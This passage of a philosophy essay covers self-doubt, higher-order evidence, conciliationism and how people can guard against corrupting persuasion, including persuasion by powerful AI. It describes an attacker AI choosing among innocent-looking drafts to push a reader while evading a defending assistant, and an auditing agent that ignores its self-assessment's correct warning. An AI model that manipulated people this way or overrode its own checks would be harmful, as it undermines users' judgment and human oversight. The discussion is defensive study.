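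Ballantyne compares this to hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that ruins a pilot's judgment while she still feels clear-headed. About a century ago, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues studied it by shutting themselves in a steel chamber and pumping out air. In one test, onlookers saw that the two men inside had turned blue and could hardly stand, so they let air back in. The men's notes from that moment include the indignant scrawl "some bastard has turned tap". A pilot who knows she may be short of oxygen can't reassure herself by rechecking her fuel calculations. She needs something that altitude doesn't affect, such as an oxygen detector.

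Deliberate attempts to correct for bias often fail too. Psychologists recommend arguing against your own first judgment, but people who try harder to do this often end up more convinced that they were right. Ballantyne concludes that in difficult disputes people can rarely justify dismissing their opponents as biased, and that they should hold many controversial views less confidently. A journal editor with a conflict of interest lets somebody else decide, and Ballantyne would like thinkers to have a similar practice.

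This should lower confidence on both sides of the dispute about corruption, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equally suspect. One could be more biased than the other even if nobody can tell from the inside which one it is.

### Answering a doubt without the reasoning in doubt

Suppose Ines accepts Dai's argument. A friend tells her that the argument is a product of corruption, because years of alarming reading have warped the judgment of everyone who finds it convincing, including her. If he is right, alarming reading is another input that corrupts people, so he can hardly deny that such inputs exist. But Ines may still have to give up the more speculative parts of the argument, such as the forecast of what powerful AI could do to people's values.

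She might answer that the forecast is well reasoned, so her judgment can't be warped. Christensen's Independence principle forbids this answer. When you assess how much someone's disagreement should count against a belief of yours, you may not rely on the reasoning that led you to that belief. He thinks a similar restriction applies to any evidence that you have reasoned badly, such as a recent meal of magic mushrooms. Without that restriction, such evidence could never matter. Suppose a woman has correctly worked out that her share of a bill is $43. Her arithmetic rules out $45, so if she gave it full weight, a hundred mathematicians who disagreed couldn't lower her confidence.

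Ines may still use facts about how she reasoned. Christensen imagines a diner who works out the bill on paper and checks it several times with a calculator. Her friend seems to take just as much care but announces a different answer. The diner can stay confident, because two people who had worked so carefully would almost never disagree. One of them is probably joking, lying or having some kind of breakdown, and she can rule out more of these possibilities for herself than for her friend. She could have planned this reasoning before she saw the bill, so it doesn't depend on the answer she got.

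Hidden corruption limits how much a person can rule out in this way. Christensen also imagines being in a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra while they feel as clear-headed as ever. If there is an even chance that he has had the drug, he should be far less confident than usual of his answers. But someone else working on the same problem can ignore whether Christensen had the drug. Similarly, the friend's accusation is serious because it includes Ines. If the friend had accused only Dai of being warped, she could go through the argument herself and accept whatever she found sound, apart from anything she had to take on Dai's word.

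How much it should worry her depends on what she knows about the influences on her own judgment. Christensen asks us to suppose that 99 percent of almanacs get 98 percent of their facts right, while the rest come from a bad publisher and get only 1 percent right. You know that yours is a good one. A stranger's almanac then contradicts it about a yes-or-no fact. If almanacs make their mistakes independently, the chance that yours is right about that fact falls from 98 percent to 60 percent. If the two almanacs then contradict each other about sixteen more facts, the stranger's is almost certainly from the bad publisher, and you can go back to trusting yours, even about the first fact.

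But if you picked your almanac at random from the same pile as the stranger's, seventeen disagreements show that one of the two is almost certainly bad, and it is as likely to be yours as the stranger's. Critic and defender are equally suspect only if they are in this position, where neither knows anything about where their own judgment came from that the other couldn't also say about theirs.

Philosophers still disagree about how to state the Independence principle. A belief may depend indirectly on most of what a person thinks, and if Ines set all of that aside, she couldn't assess her friend's accusation. Christensen suggests setting aside only the reasoning that is in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to his principle and proposes a version that avoids them.

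### What a misleading warning does to a sound belief

Now suppose the friend has good evidence. He shows Ines the records of many people who reasoned as she did, most of whom turned out to be badly wrong. Suppose also that the records are misleading in her case, because Dai's argument is sound and she has understood it. Neither of them knows this. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe, and Agolli (2026) sets out the main answers in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*

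Many hold that Ines must give up her belief. On this view, the records are higher-order evidence, evidence about whether her reasoning is sound, and they take away her justification even though the argument is good. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, gives the example of a doctor who makes a confident diagnosis and then learns that she is severely short of sleep, that she has taken a drug that distorts judgment, and that many sober colleagues disagree with her. She would be irrational to stay as confident as before, even if her diagnosis was correct. This view helps the self-defeat reply more than any other, but only if the defender has evidence like the friend's records. Telling the doctor only that doctors are fallible gives her no new reason to doubt her diagnosis, because she should already have allowed for that.

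The philosopher Michael Titelbaum thinks people can't be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so if Ines's evidence does support her belief, she should reject the warning. On this view, the self-defeat reply fails whenever the argument it targets is sound. But the view is hard to apply, because a defender who is sure of his reasoning will feel entitled to reject warnings whether or not that reasoning is correct. *Persistent disagreement* makes this complaint about a similar view held by Thomas Kelly. If Jack and Jill disagree and both stand firm, nobody can find out which of them is rational without first finding out which is right.

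On Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's view, the argument can go on justifying Ines's belief even while the records justify her in thinking that she isn't entitled to it. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia. The view seems too permissive, because Ines could put the two beliefs together, conclude that the evidence against her happens to be misleading, and dismiss every later warning in the same way.

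Lasonen-Aarnio can still criticize Ines for this. Someone who keeps their beliefs regardless of warnings has a bad habit if the warnings are usually accurate, even if one of those beliefs is justified. It would be better to revise a belief only when the warning about it is accurate. But Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people normally can't do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

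### A rule that requires people to doubt it

Epistemologists have spent years discussing a similar self-defeat argument against conciliationism, the view that you should become much less confident of a belief when people you have good reason to regard as your equals disagree with it. Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so by its own standard, anyone who accepts it should become much less confident of it.

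This isn't yet a contradiction, since people often have to doubt things that are true. The trouble comes when the doubt spreads to other beliefs. Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* describes a conciliationist named Alma who is 0.9 confident that the mind is entirely physical. She meets Bento, an equally good philosopher who disagrees, and lowers her confidence to 0.5. Bento then tells her that he also rejects conciliationism, so her confidence in that drops to 0.5 too. But if conciliationism is false, she should have stayed at 0.9 about the mind. Her 0.5 confidence about the mind now looks too low to her, even though conciliationism requires it.

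Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, holds that this kind of case refutes conciliatory views, because a person who follows a method that sometimes recommends a rival method ends up with two incompatible sets of instructions. He repairs these views by exempting the rule from itself, so that people should give way to their equals on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. To show that this isn't arbitrary, he compares the rule to a consumer magazine that always ranks itself first among consumer magazines. The editors can't consistently recommend a toaster and also say that a rival magazine, which recommends a different toaster, gives better advice.

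Christensen objects that people reach Elga's rule by the same kind of difficult philosophical reasoning that they are supposed to distrust elsewhere. To remain certain of it when better philosophers reject it, they would have to think they were unusually reliable on this one topic or had been lucky, and they have no grounds for either belief. Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that Elga's defense and Pittard's both fail. Pittard thinks the reasons for deferring to others apply only in ordinary disagreements. The magazine comparison explains why the editors have to rank their own magazine first to be consistent. But the editors of every other magazine could say the same, so the comparison gives a shopper no reason to trust this one.

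Christensen also points out that Elga's objection proves too much. Suppose you think about a complex issue for ten minutes and reach a conclusion, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have studied it for a long time and have all independently reached the opposite conclusion. Surely you should become less confident. But smart people could also unanimously reject the rule that you should become less confident in such cases, so Elga's objection would refute that rule too.

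In 2013 Christensen himself defended conciliationism by arguing that rational ideals can conflict. In his view, people should respect evidence of their own mistakes and also keep their beliefs in line with what they think their evidence supports. Someone who has good reason to doubt conciliationism may be unable to do both, but this doesn't show that either ideal is wrong.

He later came to think that even this concedes too much, because the objection assumes that epistemic akrasia is always irrational. He borrows a counterexample from Sophie Horowitz, who adapted it from Timothy Williamson. You throw a dart at a board with an invisible grid, and it can land only where two lines cross. From where you stand, you can only narrow its position down to the true point and the four points next to it. So if it lands at a point P, you should give each of the five points a probability of 0.2, which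 makes you 0.8 confident that it is at one of P's four neighbors. But you know that this much confidence is rational only if the dart is at P itself, which you think only 0.2 likely. You are therefore 0.8 confident that your own confidence is irrationally high, without having made a mistake.

If akrasia can be rational, Alma may be able to stay at 0.5 about the mind while doubting the rule that put her there. Knoks reaches a similar result with a formal model in *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*. In his example, a conciliationist who believes in free will has one friend who rejects free will and another who rejects conciliationism. Knoks argues that the conciliationist can consistently and reasonably become less confident in both views. Christensen finds this hard to do. He told the magazine 3:16 AM that he suspects he is "a bit more confident in Conciliationism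 than Conciliationism says I should be".

The corruptibility argument is easier on the people who accept it than conciliationism is. Alma's doubts about conciliationism give her a reason to stop following it. But a person can follow Dai's advice about safeguards while somebody else checks that advice, and so doesn't need an exemption like Elga's.

### Doubt as a reason to check

Agolli considers whether doubts about one's own reasoning should be able to overrule it, using the case of AI agents that review their own work. In the main example, an agent examines some software and correctly works out that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually faulty, but doesn't find any particular mistake. The warning is accepted by the agent's self-assessment, which is Agolli's term for the part that judges whether the agent's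 conclusions are justified. A designer might make the agent drop every conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Agolli shows that this veto can make the agent worse, even when the self-assessment is very reliable.

Suppose the evaluator has warned about a thousand conclusions, 900 from faulty reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping a faulty one, and scores nothing for dropping one. Keeping them all scores −800, so an agent that knows only about the warnings should drop every conclusion. But suppose the agent also has an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that is present in 95 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the faulty ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with that signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 faulty ones and scores 50.

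The self-assessment is made without access to this signal but with a separate clue, such as the result of a fallible check on one step of the reasoning. Agolli supposes that the thousand cases divide as follows.

| The agent | Its self-assessment | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Drops the conclusion | Approves | 2 | 19 |
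| Drops the conclusion | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the thousand cases. But a veto matters only when the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those 101 cases. The veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment does badly here because the agent has already dropped most of the faulty conclusions, which were the easy ones to judge correctly.

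The self-assessment's objections are still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, the self-assessment approves 39, of which 1 is faulty, and rejects 101, of which 44 are faulty. Suppose the agent must now report these conclusions to others, with the same points at stake, and loses 0.2 points for each one it has checked first. If it reports the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked, it gains 13 points. If it has them checked and reports only the sound ones, it gains 36.8. Checking the other 39 would deduct more points than it saved. Agolli concludes that a doubt can be a good reason to check a conclusion without settling whether to give it up. To give up a conclusion because of the doubt alone, people would need evidence that the doubt is usually right in the cases where it would overrule their conclusions.

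The agent can also be the one at fault. Agolli describes an auditing agent that sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a firm paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly flags the error, but the agent ignores the warning. Nobody could tell this agent from the one that was right about the software if they knew only that each agent disagreed with its self-assessment.

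The figures in the example are invented, and Agolli says that researchers haven't yet measured a signal that tracks sound reasoning in this way. A critic of human judgment can't just claim to have one, either. With these figures, the signal is worth following only if it is more than nine times as common in sound cases as in faulty ones. A feeling of clarity wouldn't qualify, since cult recruits and oxygen-starved scientists have it too.

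What Ines should do therefore depends on which accusation she faces. If her friend has the records and she has only a sense of being right, she is like the agent without a signal, and she should set the forecast aside until someone has checked it. If her friend has said only that human minds often go wrong on such subjects, she can keep her belief, tell others that it is contested, and have it checked before doing anything irreversible because of it. The general record of human error doesn't show how often people are wrong about arguments they still accept after hearing able critics, as Dai's readers heard Christiano and Shah.

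## Judging a corrupting input from outside its influence

Ines gains little from having her forecast checked by someone who has spent years on the same alarming reading. She needs a judgment that the suspect influence hasn't affected. Anyone who thinks human judgment is only partly corruptible believes such judgments exist, and the easiest one to find is often a person's own judgment from before the influence began.

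### Deciding in advance

A man on his way to a party leaves his car keys at home because he knows that by midnight he may be drunk and still feel fit to drive. Maher (1992) discusses a case like this in *Diachronic Rationality* and remarks that people seem right to discount in advance the opinions they will form while drunk.

This everyday precaution conflicts with a principle called Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It tells you to treat your future self as an expert. Write Cr0 for your confidence today and Cr1 for your confidence at some later time. Reflection then says

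Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r,

which means that your confidence in A, supposing that you will later have confidence r in it, should already be r. If you don't know what you will think later, your confidence today should be the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone with an even chance of ending up at 0.9 or at 0.3 should now be at 0.6.

The principle is sensible for ordinary learning. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen imagines a weather forecaster who at 6 p.m. announces a 50 percent chance of rain, then updates the forecast overnight. If the forecaster's procedures guarantee that the morning forecast will be below 20 percent whatever data come in, the evening forecast is defective, because he already had good reason to give a lower number.

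Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) describes Christensen's counterexample to Reflection, a drug called LSQ that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you are certain that you will take it tonight. You can then be certain that you will soon be 0.99 confident that you can fly, so Reflection requires you to be 0.99 confident now. But the drug produces this belief in people who can't fly, so having the belief later will be no evidence that you can, and your confidence should stay close to 0.

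Another case, which Briggs takes from Maher, involves persuasion. Your friend Persi, a magician, is so eloquent that he can make you certain he knows how a fair coin landed. Right now you are only 90 percent sure that he knows. If he tells the truth when he knows and guesses when he doesn't, he will be right in the 90 percent of cases where he knows and in half of the others. So when he says "heads", you should be 0.95 confident, whereas Reflection would require you to be certain. You can work out the 0.95 before he starts talking, write it on a card, and rely on the card afterwards, when you feel sure.

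A woman about to hear an investment sales talk can do the same. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the investment is sound, and her friends tell her that everyone comes out of these talks convinced. If the speaker would be just as convincing whether or not the investment was sound, her conviction afterwards is not evidence that it is, and she should stay at 10 percent. She might decide beforehand to sign nothing that day. She still has to trust her estimate of how the talk affects people. Records of earlier talks could show that this estimate was wrong, for instance if far more people had come out convinced when the investment was a good one.

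### Whether to trust the person you will become

Van Fraassen first defended Reflection with an argument about betting. Today you charge one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if you can fly. Tomorrow, under the influence of LSQ, you buy it back for 99 cents. You lose 98 cents whether or not you can fly, which suggests that something is wrong with your opinions. Briggs replies that the loss reveals self-doubt, not incoherence, because your opinions today are consistent and one of them is that you will be unreasonable tomorrow. Briggs therefore limits Reflection to people who are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence, and thinks that people who are nearly certain should come close to obeying it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise describes van Fraassen's principle as one about learning, or favorable changes in general.

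By 1995 van Fraassen no longer relied on the betting argument, but he still refused to weaken Reflection. He argued that some future states of mind don't count as opinions. A man who repeats what a hypnotist has planted in him isn't expressing his own view, so Reflection doesn't apply. In other cases the person is still in charge of what she believes, and van Fraassen thinks she should commit herself to changing her mind only for good reasons. He imagines scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes philosophical materialism. One of them, not a materialist, learns that her diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. She should say that she will take care now that she has been warned, rather than predict her conversion as she might predict that her hair will turn grey. Similarly, people who forecast rain from the ache in their chilblains start to wait for a stronger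 ache when the condition gets worse.

Hidden corruption falls between these two cases. Someone persuaded by a brilliant but wrong argument hasn't been hypnotized. She can give her reasons and answer objections, and she will probably believe she has kept her promise to change her mind only for good reasons. The promise would protect her better if she had also written down what would count as a good reason.

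She can't solve the problem by rejecting every change of mind she expects, because then she would never learn anything. The forecaster's mistake suggests a more selective test. When people expect to learn something, they usually can't predict which way it will move them on balance. If someone can already predict that a course of lectures will make her more confident of a claim, she should either be more confident now or distrust the lectures.

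Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a university where all the professors are voluntarists, who hold that people can choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that studying there would make her 0.9 confident that God exists, and Briggs says she shouldn't treat this as evidence for God. A creationist who expects a biology degree to convince her of evolution should treat that as evidence for evolution. But if her church has taught her that biologists are deceivers, she will discount it just as the agnostic does. She has to rely on her present opinion of biologists, which her church may have corrupted. She could test that opinion by checking something biologists predict, such as which layers of rock will contain which fossils. It is hard to think of a similar test for the agnostic.

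Changes in values are even harder to judge. Van Fraassen describes a boy named Pierino who values one block as much as three marbles, and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. If he sells three marbles for a block now and buys them back in a year for nine blocks, he will have the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. The loss shows that other people can exploit a boy whose values are going to change, but not whether this year's values or next year's are worse.

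### Going back to earlier beliefs

A person who didn't prepare may learn only afterwards that something has impaired her. *Bayesianism and self-doubt* (Bradley 2020) starts from another of Christensen's examples. On Sunday a scientist is highly confident that if her experiment gives result E, her theory is true. On Monday she gets E, but she also learns that someone has put a drug in her coffee that ruins people's ability to judge what a result supports. She shouldn't become confident in the theory, because she can't trust her assessment of what E supports, even though on Sunday she would have said that E supports the theory whether or not anybody drugged her.

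Bradley compares the scientist to someone who has lost a memory. A man who had spaghetti for dinner is sure of it that evening. A year later he has forgotten, and knows only that he eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so he should be 10 percent confident that he ate it on that date. Bradley argues that someone whose position has deteriorated this way should return to the prior probabilities she had earlier. The scientist has in effect lost the information that E supports her theory, so she should go back to probabilities that don't depend on it.

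For the example to work, Christensen had to add that the drug also distorts her memory of what she used to think, because otherwise she could remember Sunday's opinion and adopt it. A note written on Sunday and left in her desk drawer would therefore be enough for her to recover that opinion. So people have a good reason to record their views before they meet a powerful influence, provided that nobody can tamper with the record.

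A person trying to correct for a corrupting influence also has to know when it began. Bradley sets aside the case in which a person may have been impaired all along, which is the case that most worries a critic of human judgment. Suppose a woman leaves a cult and goes back to what she believed in January, before her first meeting. Later she learns that the friend who invited her had been influencing her beliefs since the previous autumn. Old letters and the memories of people outside the group could reveal a mistake like this, but someone who grew up in the cult has no earlier beliefs to go back to.

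### Refusing to be convinced

In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recommends a defense that doesn't depend on dates. When he was young, he found Immanuel Velikovsky's radical revision of ancient history obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth by reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and a third to a meteor strike. Each seemed to have proved his case, but they couldn't all be right.

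Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If false arguments in a field convince him as easily as true ones, he says, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence for it, and he should keep the opinion he started with. He will tell someone with a new theory of the Bronze Age that it makes complete sense, and still refuse to change his mind. This policy's great advantage is that he doesn't have to find the mistake, which he may be unable to do if the other person is much cleverer.

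He overstates this slightly, because even in ancient history true arguments may have a small advantage. He also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. But if he began by giving the theory a 1 percent chance, keeping his opinion means leaving it at 1 percent, not lowering it to 0.

Alexander uses an argument to persuade people not to be persuaded by arguments. His policy would defeat itself if it covered every argument, but he applies it only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He bases the policy on the fact that several theories of ancient history all convinced him even though they contradicted one another. He can know this from a little logic and his memory of what he read, without knowing any ancient history.

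Elsewhere in the essay he goes much further and says that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 percent of people, 99 percent of the time. A reader in that 99 percent has little reason to take the essay itself seriously. But most people who follow the policy learned it when smooth talkers fooled them, not from an essay, and it can protect them even if they couldn't defend it in an argument.

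A reader could also use the policy against Dai. A forecast about superhuman persuaders is a clever argument on a subject that nobody knows much about, so perhaps she should ignore it. The policy would then also require her to ignore clever arguments that powerful AI will be perfectly safe. She would keep whatever opinion she had before hearing either side, and the evidence about cults and frauds would still count because it doesn't depend on clever argument.

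People who follow Alexander have to trust their own judgment about which fields are deceptive and whose opinion to accept instead. Experts can also make persuasive bad arguments. A law student who commented on the essay had studied American forced sterilization laws and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for them. When the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Buck v. Bell*, only one justice dissented, and he gave no reasons. Alexander points out that in some circles the belief that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, so the same habit keeps people there believing in astrology. He is glad that some people never acquire the habit, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

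His way of finding out that he was gullible is useful in itself. A philosophy student who agrees with each week's author, even though the authors contradict one another, has learned that her agreement is weak evidence that an author is right. But the experiment is safe only if she can recover from each week's reading. Velikovsky's readers can go on to read the rebuttals, while a cult may teach its recruits to avoid rebuttals.

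### Starting with harmless pages

One researcher suggested to Dai that people might begin with inputs that are almost certainly safe and build up from there. Hardly any ordinary page of text will corrupt a sensible person's values in an hour. A computer system could run many copies of one such person, each of which reads a page, thinks for an hour, writes something for the next copy and stops. If the first pages are harmless, and each copy turns harmless pages into harmless pages, then by induction everything the system writes will be harmless, however long it runs. The researcher offered this only as an example of how someone might one day show that such a system is safe.

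The researcher had granted that very powerful reasoners could write a corrupting page, but assumed that none were around. Dai objected that writing one might take much less, perhaps just a model of the person and some fairly crude trial and error.

He also doubted that each step would preserve safety. One copy might have a philosophical revelation that is wrong and corrupting, and pass it on. If this happened by chance, the designers could run the system many times and average the results. But averaging wouldn't help if every copy shared a weakness for some bad line of argument, either because the person naturally had it or because living for an hour at a time in a strange computer system produced it.

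Assuming "hardly any" failures also gives less assurance than it seems to, because rare failures add up, as they do when a system searches for the options a person rates highest. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a system that takes a million steps has only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding any failure, and a single failure can spread to every later copy.

Dai's remaining objection was that the system's answers aren't ordinary pages, and neither are the questions people ask after reading them. Someone could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to write a page that corrupts. To rule this out, the designers would have to show that the system and the society around it stay uncorrupted together. The researcher found all these objections reasonable and had no good answer to them.

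The plan depends on people's judgment that ordinary reading is harmless, which long experience supports. It also depends on their judgment that a long chain of copies behaves like a single reader, but they have no experience with such chains. Designers could test this second judgment by planting an argument they know is bad and checking whether later copies repeat it. The test would catch only the kinds of bad argument that the designers can already recognize.

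Dai wanted a theory of how philosophical reasoning works before anyone relied on such a system, but he couldn't see what form the theory would take. Instructions in ordinary language would be too vague to make people safe, and a formal method for settling philosophical questions was far beyond anything that existed. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that a defense against AI-powered persuasion may require this theory, which could take several decades to develop.

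### A model of the uncorrupted person

In another exchange, Dai asked Christiano how his AI assistant could protect him from an attacker who wanted to convert him to some ideology through what looked like a normal conversation. Dai suggested that the assistant could model what an uncorrupted Dai might say and flag any message that didn't fit. A message far outside the usual range would be evidence that someone had corrupted Dai and was using him to influence Christiano.

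Dai then objected that people change their minds for good reasons too, so the model would have to predict how an uncorrupted Dai would develop. If he came to an unexpected conclusion through honest thought, his own assistant might warn him that mentioning it would make Christiano's assistant suspicious. People would learn to say what the filters let through, and moral progress would depend on the filters. If the early models were bad, people might never improve them, because nobody could tell an honest proposal to change a model from an attack on it.

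Christiano instead thought an assistant should look at what a message does to its reader, rather than try to guess whether the sender is corrupt. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will push Christiano towards some conclusion, an equally capable AI on his side can predict it too and take it into account. The weather forecaster's mistake was to ignore a change he could already predict, and Christiano's assistant would help him avoid the same mistake.

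An attacker could try to hide by choosing among normal messages. Suppose each remark an honest friend makes is as likely to push you away from a conclusion as towards it. The attacker's AI drafts ten such remarks and sends the one that pushes you furthest towards the conclusion. Any one of the messages it sends could have come from the friend. But twenty of them will almost certainly all push you towards the conclusion, which would happen with twenty of the friend's remarks only about once in a million times. Christiano thought a defender would notice a pattern like this after a few messages.

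An honest friend's remarks, like an attacker's, may push mostly toward one conclusion if that conclusion is true. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty. The attacker knows which drafts he threw away, but the defender sees only what arrived, so he can't easily tell a biased selection of arguments from a good case. Christiano expected this to matter when the right answer depends on something that other people know and the defender doesn't. He also suggested that during a dangerous period, people could postpone difficult moral questions and have their assistants rely only on carefully chosen sources.

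Both proposals require trusting an AI system's judgment. Dai's filter also requires trusting that Dai was uncorrupted when the assistant learned what he was like. Bradley's scientist would have the same problem if she didn't know when the drugging began. To test either system, people could hire someone to argue them into an arbitrary conclusion over several months and see whether the system notices. They could also check for false alarms by showing it letters from people who changed their minds for reasons that nearly everyone now accepts, such as slave owners who became abolitionists.

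### Recognizing better judgment than one's own

A filter that compares people with their earlier selves will flag as suspect anyone who has become much wiser. People who want help from a better judge have to recognize one, and several writers connected with the research organization Forethought have discussed whether people can do this.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, gives roughly 60 percent odds that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One of his reasons is that recognizing good philosophy is easier than doing it. Many people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write like him. Human philosophers could therefore grade AI systems and help produce some that are slightly better at philosophy than they are. Those systems could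 then grade the next generation, and so on, in what he calls an escalating ladder. The graders would reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views.

Alexander's experience with Velikovsky counts against this. He could see that some of the cranks were brilliant, but not that they were wrong. If graders confuse eloquence with good reasoning even slightly, they will select systems that are a little too eloquent, and those systems may then reward eloquence more heavily in the next round. Adelstein mentions that the ladder could also fail if the ability to recognize better work runs out at some level, or if a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian reason equally well and never agree. On a podcast with Adelstein, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubted that systems which evaluate their own successors would work as well as they need to.

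Adelstein thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. The developers would test the systems on questions whose answers people can check, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about philosophy. People could pick the best performers without judging any philosophy, but they would have to trust that the way of reasoning that works best in science also works best in ethics. Adelstein admits that it might not, because ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

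If AI systems that did equally well in science gave opposite answers in ethics, that would show that success in science isn't enough to get ethics right. If they agreed, Adelstein would take it as a sign that they were finding the truth. But he also expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from the human writing they are trained on. Systems that learned from the same writing could agree because they had absorbed the same mistake.

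In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) lists tests that AI systems should pass before people let them make most high-stakes decisions. Professional philosophers should consider the systems better at philosophy than the best humans. The systems should have made good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company, and people should first spend a period making the big decisions in consultation with them. The systems should also be willing to change their values in response to moral arguments.

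This last requirement conflicts with Dale and Saad's advice that it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little than too much. A system that never changed its values could not correct its designers' mistakes. But a system that changes them whenever an argument is persuasive enough is open to the kind of attack Dai feared. Running a company well for ten years would not show how the system responds to an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.
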